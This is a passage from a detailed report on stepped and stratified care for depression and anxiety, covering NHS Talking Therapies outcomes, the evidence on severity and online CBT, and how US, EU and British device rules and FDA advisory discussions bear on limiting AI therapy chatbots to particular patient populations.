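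Patients fill in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, an anxiety questionnaire and a measure of daily functioning at every session. Anyone who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9, or 8 or more on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, counts as a clinical case. Patients recover if they start above at least one of these thresholds and finish below both. Because scores vary from week to week, the service also counts reliable change, which is at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 11 to 9 has recovered if their anxiety score is also low, even though they have barely changed. Someone who goes from 24 to 12 has improved a great deal but has not recovered. Reliable recovery requires both a reliable improvement and final scores below the thresholds.

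General questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 can miss disabling problems. A person with agoraphobia who never leaves the house may feel little anxiety there and score below the threshold on both. NHS England therefore asks therapists to add a questionnaire for the specific disorder. An app that admitted people by their PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores alone would class such a person as mild.

The practitioner and a supervisor review progress at set points rather than moving a patient up on the basis of a single score. Someone who is still a clinical case after low-intensity treatment should get a full course of high-intensity therapy without needing a new referral. NHS England (2025) restated this rule for everyone who does not fully recover at the lower step.

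### How many people recover, and how many move up

The service received 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026, and 674,683 ended in a completed course of treatment, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). A course counts as complete after as few as two sessions, though the average was 8.6. The recovery rate was 50.1%, but there is no untreated comparison group, and some patients would have got better anyway. About half of patients finish treatment without recovering, so what happens after a first treatment fails matters a great deal.

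The annual report's headline figures don't include movement between steps, but two studies allow a rough estimate. In *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*, Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) used records from four services and found that about 31% of patients who started with one-to-one low-intensity treatment (2,934 of 9,540) went on to at least one high-intensity session. This excludes people with PTSD, social anxiety or generalized anxiety. Delgadillo and colleagues followed a group in ordinary stepped care, where just under 10% of patients who started at low intensity (28 of 289) moved up. Yet 55% of the depressed patients in the ordinary stepped care group had not recovered by their last session.

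With step-up rates like these, patients who start too low often don't reach the right treatment, although supporters describe stepped care as self-correcting. One reason is that patients drop out, as about 31% did in the Delgadillo trial. Another is that moving up usually means a new therapist and often a second wait. Thew and colleagues had ten therapists trained in both low- and high-intensity treatment see 43 patients, switching between intensities as needed. These patients finished 121 days sooner than similar patients who took the two steps in sequence, and needed about four fewer sessions. Reliable recovery was 54% in the blended group and 45% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance, and slightly more patients in the blended group got worse. NHS England has found that services which move up more of their unrecovered patients have higher overall recovery rates,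 although those services may also be better in other ways.

### Choosing the level of care at the start

Stratified care is meant to avoid the failed first step by assigning patients to a treatment intensity at the start, based on their predicted needs. Australia does this with its Initial Assessment and Referral tool, which family doctors and other clinicians use to rate a person from 0 (no problem) to 4 (the most serious) in eight areas. Four areas count most: symptoms and distress, risk of harm, daily functioning, and the effect of other conditions such as physical illness or drug use. The other four are the person's treatment history, stresses in their life and surroundings, support from family and others, and their engagement and motivation.

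The ratings indicate one of five levels of care, from self-management through low, moderate and high intensity to acute and specialist services. The clinician and the patient can choose a different level. Australian policy calls the system stepped care, but patients can start at a higher level without treatment at a lower one having failed first.

This approach handles the two invented patients much better than a depression score does. The accountant would get high ratings for symptoms and functioning but low ones for risk, stress at home and lack of support. The young man's questionnaire score would matter much less than his recent self-harm, his unstable housing and his decision to stop medication. The drawback is that somebody has to make these judgments. A questionnaire can record whether a user has family nearby, but a doctor who knows the family may be better able to judge whether they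 will help.

Delgadillo and colleagues tested a version of stratified care based on statistical prediction. They randomly assigned 30 clinicians in four services in northern England to use either an algorithm's recommendations or the usual stepped care rules when assessing new patients, and the clinicians enrolled 951 patients. The algorithm estimated each person's chance of full remission from employment status, ethnicity, and scores for depression, anxiety, daily functioning and personality traits. It classed people with a poor outlook as complex and recommended that they start with high-intensity therapy. It classed the rest as standard and recommended low-intensity treatment unless they had a condition that calls for high-intensity therapy, such as PTSD. About 24% of patients were complex by this definition, which is narrower than the usual sense of the word.

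| Depressed patients who recovered | Stratified care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% |

Recovery here meant finishing below 10 on the PHQ-9 after a fall of at least 6 points. The overall difference is one more recovery for every 14 patients and is unlikely to be due to chance. Stratified care cost about £105 more per patient. Recovery from anxiety did not differ significantly.

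The researchers had expected complex cases to gain most, because the algorithm was meant to spare them a treatment that was too light, but the clear gain was among standard cases. The trial's size may explain this better than anything about complex patients, since only 65 complex cases in the stepped care group entered the comparison. The result for complex patients is compatible with a large benefit or with none.

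The gain among standard cases may have come from giving more people intensive therapy rather than from matching them well, as Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge. In the stratified group, 57% of patients received high-intensity therapy at some point, compared with 29% in the stepped care group. Based on the figures for where patients started, at least 30% of standard cases in the stratified group began at high intensity, compared with at most 26% in the stepped care group. A fairer test of the algorithm would keep the number of high-intensity places the same and compare ways of choosing who gets them.

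The results also call for some caution because clinicians knew which group they were in before they recruited patients, and the groups differed at the start. Patients in the stratified group were more depressed and more likely to be unemployed, which probably biased the comparison against stratified care. But their treatment lasted longer on average, so they had more time to recover before the final questionnaire.

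### Does severity predict who benefits?

The Delgadillo algorithm was good at identifying people who would do badly. Complex patients recovered less often than standard ones in both groups. But a person with a poor outlook can still gain as much from a treatment as anyone else. Suppose an online course lowers everyone's PHQ-9 score by 3 points more than waiting would. Someone who starts at 11 will probably finish below the threshold of 10, while someone who starts at 20 probably won't. Judged by recovery rate, the course would look useless for the second person, even though both benefited equally.

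Studies that follow only treated patients can mislead in the opposite direction. In *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service*, people who started with severe symptoms improved by 1.36 standard deviations and those with moderate symptoms by 1.00. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many of them would have improved without treatment, so these figures alone don't make a strong case for offering web treatment to the severely depressed. Only a comparison group can separate the improvement that would have happened anyway from the effect of the program.

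The most relevant evidence therefore comes from analyses that pool individual patients' records from many controlled trials. In 2013, Peter Bower and colleagues pooled the records of 2,470 patients from 16 trials of low-intensity treatment for depression. *The Contribution of "Individual Participant Data" Meta-Analyses of Psychotherapies for Depression* reports that patients who were more depressed at the start gained more relative to the control group. The extra gain was small, about 1 point on a 63-point depression scale for each standard deviation of initial severity. *A Low-Intensity Internet-Based Intervention Focused on the Promotion of Positive Affect* reports the cautious interpretation that these treatments work about equally well across the range of severity, and cites another pooled analysis in which initial severity made no difference.

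Other reviews mostly agree. *Efficacy of web-based self-management interventions for depressive symptoms* found an average benefit of 0.57 standard deviations in mildly depressed groups and 0.54 in moderately to severely depressed ones, although the estimate for mild depression was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. In 24 trials of online CBT with human guidance, people with more severe symptoms were somewhat more likely to reach remission, according to *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions*. Alcohol problems, anxiety and earlier episodes of depression did not predict who benefited from guided online CBT. That finding is hard to reconcile with the usual case for sending complex patients elsewhere. Thew and colleagues, for instance, chose patients for blended treatment because they had features associated with poor recovery after low-intensity treatment,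 such as a problem lasting over two years, a second mental illness or a history of trauma. Patients with those features will probably need more help afterwards, but that doesn't show that the first treatment failed to help them.

In 2021, Eirini Karyotaki and colleagues compared online CBT with and without a human guide, again using individual patients' records. Their review covered 39 trials. Both forms worked better than usual care or a waiting list, and guided CBT worked better than unguided at the end of treatment. Guidance made little difference for people with PHQ-9 scores from 5 to 9, but above 9 its benefit grew with severity. *Culturally Adapted Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hong Kong People* notes that the average advantage of guidance had disappeared by six and twelve months. A guide may therefore speed up recovery more than it changes the eventual outcome.

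Bower's result seems to favor giving severely depressed people simple treatments, and Karyotaki's seems to favor keeping them away from software. They are compatible because they answer different questions. Bower compared low-intensity treatment with a control group, while Karyotaki compared two versions of the treatment with each other. These invented figures for the average fall in PHQ-9 scores are consistent with both:

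| Starting score | No treatment | Unguided program | Guided program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The person who starts at a score of 18 improves more in either program than the person who starts at 8. Having a guide adds 1.5 points of improvement for the person who starts at 18, but only 0.2 for the person who starts at 8. Even with a guide, the person who starts at 18 finishes at 10.5, which is still a clinical case, and should move up to the next step of care.

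On this evidence, it makes sense to add a human guide at a score of about 10, but not to turn people away. A company that refused everyone above 10 would turn away people who stand to gain at least as much as those it accepted. Whether to refuse them depends on what they would get instead. Those who can see a therapist next week should do so, but for most people facing six months on a waiting list, even the unguided program would be better than nothing.

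Any cut-off is also less precise than it looks. NHS England treats a change of less than 6 points on the PHQ-9 as possible noise, so someone could score 12 one week and 9 the next without any real change. A hard limit at 10 would therefore admit or refuse many people depending on the day they filled in the form. Repeating the questionnaire a week later would help, and so would letting people near the cut-off start with closer follow-up.

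None of this research supports removing limits based on acuity. Trials of online treatment commonly exclude people at risk of suicide. The severely depressed people who take part have agreed to try self-help, so they may be more hopeful or better organized than others with the same depression score.

### What carries over to AI tools

Repeated measurement is the easiest part of stepped care to apply to apps. An app can ask for a PHQ-9 score every week at almost no cost, and its maker could copy the NHS thresholds directly, suggesting more help to anyone still above 10 after six weeks and having a person contact anyone whose score rises by 6 points. This would be more useful than a strict check at the start because it responds to how each person's treatment is going. But the NHS gets scores from nearly all its patients because they complete the forms as part of seeing a clinician. App users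 can ignore the questionnaire, and those who are getting worse may be the most likely to do so.

It is much less clear whether a chatbot counts as guided or unguided treatment. The guides in the online CBT trials were people. A chatbot can answer questions and send encouragement as a guide does, and it is available at any hour. If guidance works because of those things, a chatbot might suit people with more severe depression than an ordinary self-help course does. If guidance works because patients don't want to let down someone who will notice whether they did the exercises, software may not replace it. The Limbic trial in the previous section gives some support to the second view, since people used the app far more than the workbook but improved no faster. That evidence is not conclusive, because the trial did not include a human guide. A better trial would randomly assign people across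 the full range of severity to a chatbot alone, a chatbot with a human guide, or a workbook with a human guide.

*Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* describes a small trial in which 28 people started a 13-session online course with the option of adding human contact. Twenty moved up at least one step. For 15 people the added step was a phone call, and only two needed a psychiatrist. About 54% finished the course, compared with 32% of those who started it without the steps. The trial is too small to generalize from, but it suggests that most of the extra help could be cheap, and that a company planning to provide human contact only for rare emergencies may be planning for far too little.

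Recovery rates also give providers an incentive to favor mild cases. NHS England warns services against concentrating on less severe patients, because this raises the recovery rate without helping people more. A chatbot maker that accepts only mild cases would also have a higher recovery rate, and could present the restriction as a safety measure. Because the rate depends so heavily on which patients are accepted, buyers should ask how much better users did than a comparison group.

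The organization around the treatment is the hardest part of stepped care to copy. About 7% of treatments in NHS Talking Therapies use approved digital tools, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services*. Those patients have had an assessment, and the service that gave them the software also employs the therapists they would see next. Suppose one patient's score rises from 9 at the start to 16 in the fourth week. NHS England expects services to have a system for acting on a worsening score even if the patient misses the next appointment. The practitioner can raise the case with a supervisor and arrange high-intensity therapy, and the therapist can read the earlier notes.

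With a stand-alone app, the same person might get a message advising them to see a doctor. They would have to find one, wait for an appointment and explain everything again, and the company might never learn whether they saw one. If the app also enforced a ceiling of 15, it would cut them off just as they got worse. Stepped care can start people on a light treatment because somebody remains responsible for them when it fails. A company that wants to make the same argument for its chatbot needs its own clinicians, or an agreement with a clinic that will take its users, before it sets the cut-off.

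## How do medical device rules tie a tool to a population?

Stepped care relies on clinicians to match patients to treatments. Under medical device law, regulators do part of this matching in advance by authorizing a product for a stated use and usually for a stated group of patients. These limits are mostly based on diagnosis, age and supervision by a clinician, and rarely on severity. Two large gaps remain, because a maker can avoid review by offering its chatbot for general wellbeing, and a clinician may prescribe an authorized product to someone outside its stated group.

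### Intended use and indications

Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, defines intended use as "the objective intent of the manufacturer" in its 2014 framework, *Software as a Medical Device*. Regulators infer that intent from the specifications, instructions and other material that the maker publishes. A disclaimer in the terms of service therefore has little effect if the advertisements promise relief from depression.

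Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, as FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains. A chatbot is therefore a device if it is sold as a treatment for depression, but not if the same code is sold as a writing assistant.

A device's indication is narrower than its intended use, and most population limits belong in the indication. When FDA (2024) cleared Rejoyn, a phone app for major depression, it compared the app with reSET, an older app for substance use disorders. The agency decided that both had the same intended use, computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, and that only their indications differed. A maker can therefore move to a very different group of patients within the same legal category if it has clinical data for the new group.

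IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists what a good statement of intended use covers: the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications and the software's function. It calls the patient population "an important boundary" and suggests defining it by one or more of age, sex, disability, diagnosis and vulnerability. It also treats two identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. By that reasoning, Tessa for healthy young women at risk of an eating disorder and Tessa for people who already have one would be two devices, even with the same script.

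Contraindications, which name the people who should not use a product, are the most direct way to write a population limit. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), includes a form on which makers describe their products. Makers can list a group as contraindicated either because evidence shows the product is unsafe or ineffective for that group, or because evidence is lacking either way. The second ground would cover most of the people whom chatbot trials exclude.

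### The US rule for behavioral therapy software

The United States sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only meet general controls, such as registration, honest labeling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Makers bring most class II products to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If a new kind of device has no such equivalent, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new class I or class II category for it, a procedure called De Novo classification.

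ReSET took the De Novo route in 2017, and the category that resulted, 21 CFR 882.5801, covers computerized behavioral therapy devices for psychiatric disorders. It was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 21*. FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* gives the full text. The software must deliver therapy for a specific condition, on prescription, alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. The special controls then require three things:

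- Clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioral therapy for the disorder and validate the model as the software delivers it.
- Detailed software documentation, with testing and an analysis of hazards.
- Labels for patients and physicians warning that the product is not a standalone therapy and does not replace medication, plus a summary of the clinical testing for physicians.

The rule controls risk by keeping a clinician involved, much as NHS Talking Therapies does when it gives patients an app. It sets no severity limit, but it requires separate evidence for each disorder, so a maker cannot use a depression trial to enter the market for panic disorder.

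*FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a set of slides by an FDA official, lists the dangers that the controls address as ineffective treatment that lets the condition worsen, software failure that delays access, and misuse of the product. The list omits harmful advice from the software itself. That omission made sense for software that delivers fixed lessons and exercises, but it suits a generative chatbot poorly, and the FDA has been considering separate limits for such chatbots.

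Scott also lists six products under the rule, for substance use disorders, opioid use disorder, chronic insomnia, postpartum depression, major depression and generalized anxiety disorder. Only the summary for MamaLift Plus mentions severity. Its maker, Curio, says it treats "mild to moderate" postpartum depression in patients aged 22 and over who are also under a clinician's care. So US regulators can write a severity limit into an indication. Other indications set different limits. ReSET's excludes people on opioid replacement therapy and people whose only problem is alcohol. The indication for Motivista, the schizophrenia app, requires stable hallucinations and delusions, which is closer to a limit on acuity.

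### What the Rejoyn label allows

Rejoyn, from the drug company Otsuka, is a six-week program of 18 memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and 18 short lessons based on CBT. Its indication limits it to patients who are at least 22, have major depressive disorder, take an antidepressant and have a clinician who manages their outpatient care.

The warnings leave escalation entirely to people. The brochure for Rejoyn tells clinicians that the app does not monitor symptoms and cannot alert them. It says they should instruct patients to contact a health professional, call 911 or go to an emergency room if their depression gets worse or they think about harming themselves or anyone else.

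These conditions correctly separate the two invented patients from the first section without using a depression score. The accountant with severe but stable depression qualifies if she takes an antidepressant, since her doctor already sees her every two weeks. The young man is old enough at 24, but he has bipolar disorder instead of major depression and has stopped his medication, and either fact excludes him.

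Rejoyn's trial enrolled a narrower group of people than the label describes. The table below draws on FDA's clearance summary and an interview with one of the app's developers in *Inside Rejoyn a Breakthrough for Major Depression*.

| | Indication and main warnings | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 and over | 22 to 64 |
| Severity | No limit | Above 18 on a clinician's depression scale, roughly moderate or worse |
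| Other illness | Not mentioned | No psychotic or bipolar disorder at any time in life |
| Suicide risk | Instructions to seek help | Significant risk excluded |
| Medication | Any antidepressant | Stable on a single antidepressant that had not worked well enough; treatment-resistant patients excluded |
| Contact with staff | Clinician-managed outpatient care | A phone call or video visit every week for six weeks |

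The Rejoyn trial left out people with mild symptoms, and its participants started with an average PHQ-9 score of 15.3, in the moderately severe band. The indication still allows doctors to prescribe Rejoyn for mild major depression, for which the trial offers no evidence. Most proposals for population limits address the opposite problem, the use of a tool in patients with more severe illness.

The difference in contact probably matters more for safety. During the treatment period, six Rejoyn users (3.2%) and nine people using a sham app (4.8%) developed clinically important suicidal thoughts or behavior, even though the researchers had excluded anyone at significant risk. Staff spoke to every participant weekly, so they could notice these problems. The label requires a clinician but does not specify how often they should check on the patient, and an ordinary prescriber might not speak to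 the patient again until the six weeks are over.

Even in this select group, the benefit was small. On a 60-point clinician-rated scale, depression scores fell by 9.0 points with Rejoyn and 7.3 with the sham app. That difference narrowly missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance. An analysis of everyone randomized found a difference of 2.1 points, which met the threshold, and the FDA cleared the app.

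Participants with at least moderate anxiety at the start improved by 3.6 points more with Rejoyn than with the sham app, about twice the advantage in the whole group. Otsuka ran several subgroup analyses without correcting for multiple tests, so this may be a chance finding. But it does not support the idea that depressed people with a second problem should lose access first.

### How the patient changes the risk class

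The 2014 IMDRF framework ties risk to the patient more closely than the US classes do. It lists many factors that affect how dangerous software is, including the patient's fragility, the stage of the disease, and how well the user can detect a mistake. It condenses the factors that a statement of intended use can reveal into two questions: how much the software's output matters to the health decision, and how serious the patient's situation is. Together, the answers determine a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), as FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* explains.

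| State of the patient | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A tool drives management when it guides the next step, for instance by triaging patients or flagging early signs of disease. It informs management when it supplies background information for someone else to weigh. A product for a fragile population, such as children or other high-risk patients, is more likely to fall in the critical row. IMDRF presents the categories, which are not legal classes, as a common vocabulary that each country would still have to adapt to its own law.

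The grid suits diagnostic software better than a therapy chatbot because it assumes that software produces information for someone to act on. In chatbot therapy, the conversation is itself the treatment. A maker could argue that its chatbot only informs users, who decide for themselves whether to try a breathing exercise. That argument would lower a product for people in a serious condition from category III to category I. It is weak when there is no clinician between the software and the patient, because the user has nobody else's judgment to weigh against the chatbot's.

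Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation classifies software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Such software is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. MHRA expects almost every mental health product that counts as a device to be at least class IIa under this rule, which means that an independent body has to approve it before sale.

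Rule 11's test is based on the harm a bad decision could cause, which depends heavily on whether the patient is in danger. That is closer to acuity than to the distinction between mild and severe illness, which the rule doesn't mention.

Great Britain still uses older rules, which MHRA applies in two stages. It first decides whether the product is a device. A product is a device if it has a medical purpose and does something more complex than storing data, passing on messages, showing fixed content or making a calculation that users can easily check. MHRA counts an AI therapist as treatment and as high functionality, so a chatbot for clinical depression is a device. A digital workbook with the same advice in fixed chapters is not a device, because it only shows fixed content.

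A tool for symptoms below the clinical level does not normally have a medical purpose. MHRA's example is an app for poor sleep offered only for wellbeing. The same app becomes medical if its maker extends it to insomnia disorder, claims that it prevents depression, or aims it at people with another diagnosed illness. A stress-relief tool for people with epilepsy is medical even if their stress is mild.

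The MHRA also looks for signs that an app's real users are ill, such as NHS services recommending it, or the app including a questionnaire like the PHQ-9 and letting people continue whatever they score. A maker that wants to stay outside British device law therefore has a reason to turn away high scorers. The population limit then serves to keep the product unregulated, and patients get no assurance that anyone has tested it on the people it accepts.

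The second stage sets the class, and severity has almost no effect on it. The British rules put software in class IIa if it makes a direct diagnosis or supplies decisive information for one, and most other therapy software in class I. Makers of class I products certify their own compliance and register with MHRA. A chatbot that treats severe depression without diagnosing anyone could therefore be in the lowest class. In practice, the EU rules often apply as well, because they cover Northern Ireland and many app stores treat the UK as one market. The government is still drafting new classification rules, and MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* gives autumn 2028 as the end date for the agency's current project on these products.

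### One chatbot offered to four groups

Suppose a company builds a generative chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and teaches CBT exercises. It sells the chatbot directly to adults, with no clinician involved. The company considers offering the same, unchanged software for everyday stress, mild depression, severe depression and psychosis.

| Offered for | United States | IMDRF grid | EU Rule 11 | Great Britain |
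|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stress | Outside FDA review if low risk | Outside the grid if it has no medical purpose | Not a device if it has no medical purpose | Not a device if only for wellbeing |
| Mild depression | Device; does not fit the existing rule without a prescription and a clinician | II, or higher if depression counts as serious | IIa at least | Class I, or IIa if it diagnoses |
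| Severe depression | Same | III or IV | IIb or III | Same |
| Psychosis | Same | III or IV | IIb or III | Same |

The largest legal change in most columns comes between the first two rows, where the product becomes a device. Under US and British law, the class is then the same for all three illnesses. The FDA would still require separate evidence for each indication, and without a prescription and a supervising clinician the company would need a De Novo decision or premarket approval for any of them. The US therefore ties the product to a population more through the evidence and the label than through the class.

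The boundary between stress and mild depression is also the easiest to dispute. Few people who feel low and sleep badly know whether they have reached a clinical threshold. The company could advertise help with stress, never name an illness, and still attract mostly people with anxiety disorders.

In Europe, the argument over a chatbot for mild depression would be about the words "may cause" in Rule 11. Some mildly depressed users will become suicidal, and a chatbot that misses the signs could contribute to a death, so a literal reading could put every depression chatbot in class III. The company would answer that its software helps users choose exercises, a decision that very rarely leads to a death. Class IIa seems defensible for a tool that only suggests exercises and passes every crisis to a human. It is much harder to defend if the chatbot keeps talking to a suicidal user, because it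 is then making decisions that could contribute to a death.

A diagnosis of psychosis covers people in very different states. A patient whose symptoms have been stable for a year might count as serious on the IMDRF grid, while one who has just stopped taking medication would count as critical. The company could narrow its indication to stable patients, as Motivista's maker did, but it would then need a way to tell when a patient is no longer stable.

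Adding a screening step could raise a device's regulatory class. MHRA treats triage and risk assessment as diagnostic tasks, and software whose output decides a patient's treatment can move from class I to class IIa. The EU's Rule 22 puts a therapeutic device in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. A chatbot that assesses users and chooses their treatment might fit that description. A plain PHQ-9 form with visible scoring is legally safer in Britain, where MHRA accepts it as a calculation users can check. The companies with the most sophisticated screening may therefore face the most regulation, which is a bad incentive if regulators want better screening.

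### Calling a chatbot a wellness product

In the United States, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a medical device. The FDA does not intend to check whether other low-risk wellness products are devices or whether they comply with device rules. According to its January 2026 guidance, the absence of such a check does not mean a product is safe or effective.

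Whether an app needs authorization depends on what its maker claims. Without authorization, a maker may offer to manage stress, promote relaxation or boost self-esteem, but not to treat an anxiety disorder. It may also promote healthy habits that may help people live well with a chronic condition. The FDA's examples include an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise to help with "living well with anxiety". The same person could download an app for any of these purposes, and only the one for treating an anxiety disorder would need authorization.

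To qualify, a product must make a wellness claim and also be low risk. It is not low risk if it is invasive or implanted, or if its technology could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA's examples of products that fail this test include tanning lamps, lasers, brain stimulation and devices that draw blood. All of them are physical, and the guidance does not discuss conversation as a source of harm.

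A critic could still argue that a therapy-like chatbot fails the test. FDA advises makers to consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate behavioral therapy software. A maker would reply that a stress coach is a different type of product because it does not treat psychiatric disorders. The guidance does not resolve this dispute. The critic's argument is stronger when the chatbot uses the same exercises as the authorized products and responds to whatever the user discloses, including an illness.

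The guidance also discourages wellness companies from screening their users. A wellness product may suggest that a professional evaluation could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, apply a clinical threshold or send ongoing alerts to manage a condition. This passage follows a discussion of body sensors, so it may not apply to questionnaires. On a strict reading, though, a stress chatbot that told a user "your score suggests severe depression" would risk becoming a device. In Britain, letting users continue regardless of their score would be a sign of medical purpose. A company selling in both countries could satisfy both regulators by stopping high scorers and vaguely suggesting that they see a professional, but that message would do little to help someone who is severely depressed.

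The FDA does sometimes look past a wellness label. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, over a feature that estimated blood pressure and was advertised as giving "medical grade" insights, according to National Law Review. WHOOP had made a specific claim about a measurement that doctors use. The agency would have fewer such claims to cite against a chatbot that talks to people about their sadness but never mentions illness.

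Some people would therefore judge chatbots by what they do. They reason that a product that offers regular sessions, teaches CBT and adapts to a user's symptoms is delivering treatment, and that a disclaimer does not change the risk. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records a February 2026 discussion in which regulators, clinicians, companies and other participants thought that simple disclaimers were insufficient and that a product's actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a device. The report is not MHRA policy.

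Defenders of these products can reply that a chatbot is not professional treatment. It has no license and makes no diagnosis, and its users know that it is software. People have always taken their troubles to friends, priests and self-help books, none of which need a regulator's permission. Under US law, whether a product is a medical device also depends on its maker's intent, so a chatbot meant only to keep lonely people company does not become one just because some of them are depressed.

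This reply is convincing for general-purpose chatbots, whose makers offer them for almost anything, but much weaker for a product built around therapy. Device law does not require a product to replace a professional. Rejoyn, for example, is a device but, according to its label, not a standalone therapy. The comparison with books also fails under MHRA's approach, which exempts fixed content because it does not adapt to the reader. That leaves the argument about intent, but when a company trains its chatbot on therapy techniques and advertises it to people who feel hopeless, that is good evidence that it intends the chatbot for therapeutic use.

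Judging a tool by its function is also difficult, because the same words can be medical or not depending on who hears them. Participants at the workshop gave the example of advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is a lifestyle tip for most people but might be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. Similarly, a chatbot's suggestion to get up early and see friends is ordinary encouragement for a bored student but a standard part of treatment for a depressed one. Judging a tool by its function therefore still requires considering which population it serves.

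### Prescribing outside the indication

An indication limits what the maker may promote, but clinicians may lawfully prescribe an authorized device to other patients, which is called off-label use. A US psychiatrist could prescribe Rejoyn to a 19-year-old, or to a patient who has stopped taking antidepressants because of side effects, although its maker, Otsuka, could not advertise it for either.

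There are good reasons to allow this. Trials exclude many of the people clinics see, and companies have little incentive to run a new trial for every small group. A psychiatrist who has treated a 19-year-old for three years may have sound reasons to think that an app tested on 22-year-olds will suit him. If the indication were binding, the patient would have to wait until he turned 22, even though the treatment's risks probably don't change at that age.

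The case for off-label use depends on the clinician knowing the patient, and a prescription does not guarantee that. Rejoyn's brochure says patients can book a virtual consultation with a telehealth company for $29. Even a careful clinician there has no history with the patient and might never learn about a manic episode five years ago unless the patient mentions it. The trial excluded people with bipolar disorder, but the indication omits this, so reading it would not remind the clinician to ask.

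When the company sells directly to consumers, no clinician makes the decision. Participants at the MHRA workshop worried that ordinary users may not know a product's tested scope or notice when the product goes beyond it. They wanted makers to watch customer reviews and performance data for signs of off-label use, and suggested that clinicians and health services act as "smoke detectors". They also recommended building limits into the software, such as restricting answers to set uses, switching off diagnostic output in non-clinical tools and directing people to a professional when they enter something high-risk.

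Such limits matter more for large language models than for older devices, because the indication describes only a small part of what the software can do. Rejoyn's exercises are useless for planning a change of medication, so nobody will use them for that. But a chatbot designed for mild depression can discuss lithium doses or hearing voices unless its maker prevents it, and the maker may not have tested it on either topic.

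Workshop participants also noted that people who meet a refusal may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that answers the question, so strict limits could push users away from the products with the most safeguards. They proposed that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. That would close the gap in principle, but general-purpose chatbots would have to recognize medical advice across millions of ordinary conversations, and many people who use health information sensibly would lose access to it. A more modest rule would let a regulated chatbot answer general questions about an illness outside its indication, but require it to refuse to treat that illness and to connect the user to someone who can.

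## What limits has the FDA considered for generative AI therapy?

The FDA has not yet set limits for generative therapy chatbots, which fit its current rule poorly, but it has asked for advice on them. In November 2025, its advisory committee was most comfortable with a chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults, and would consider over-the-counter use only for mild depression. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on matching the evidence for a product to how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it leaves open which products count as medical devices.

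### The November 2025 committee meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met online on November 6, 2025. According to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, which left out general-purpose chatbots. The agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but none used generative AI for mental health.

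The FDA had no real product to discuss, so it used a hypothetical one. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a chatbot, built on a large language model, that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. The patient in the example has been diagnosed with major depression, is sometimes tearful because of growing stress, and has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software. The FDA then varied who could use the chatbot and who would supervise it.

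| Version | Users | Supervision | Committee's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Adults with diagnosed major depression who are not in therapy | A clinician prescribes it; the patient uses it alone at home | Substantial, but the lowest of the five |
| Over the counter | People with diagnosed major depression | None after the diagnosis | Significantly higher |
| Autonomous, depression only | People with symptoms but no diagnosis | None | Substantially higher again |
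| Autonomous, several conditions | People who feel sad and may have no diagnosis | None | Highest |
| Pediatric | Patients aged 21 and younger | As in the prescription version | Substantially higher than for adults |

### Prescription use by adults

Even the prescription version would be more permissive than the current rule. The FDA described it as a standalone treatment for adults aged 22 and over, whereas Rejoyn and similar products must carry a warning that they are not standalone therapies.

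Committee members thought the chatbot could give people earlier access to therapy, especially in rural areas, and identify patients who needed more care. They worried that it would miss signs of self-harm, give unsafe advice or change its behavior over time. Most of their safeguards depended on the prescriber. A clinician would first check for other causes of the patient's symptoms, such as drug use or a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. The app could have a single-tap button to get help. The prescriber would also receive information about how the patient was using the chatbot, which Rejoyn's prescribers do not get.

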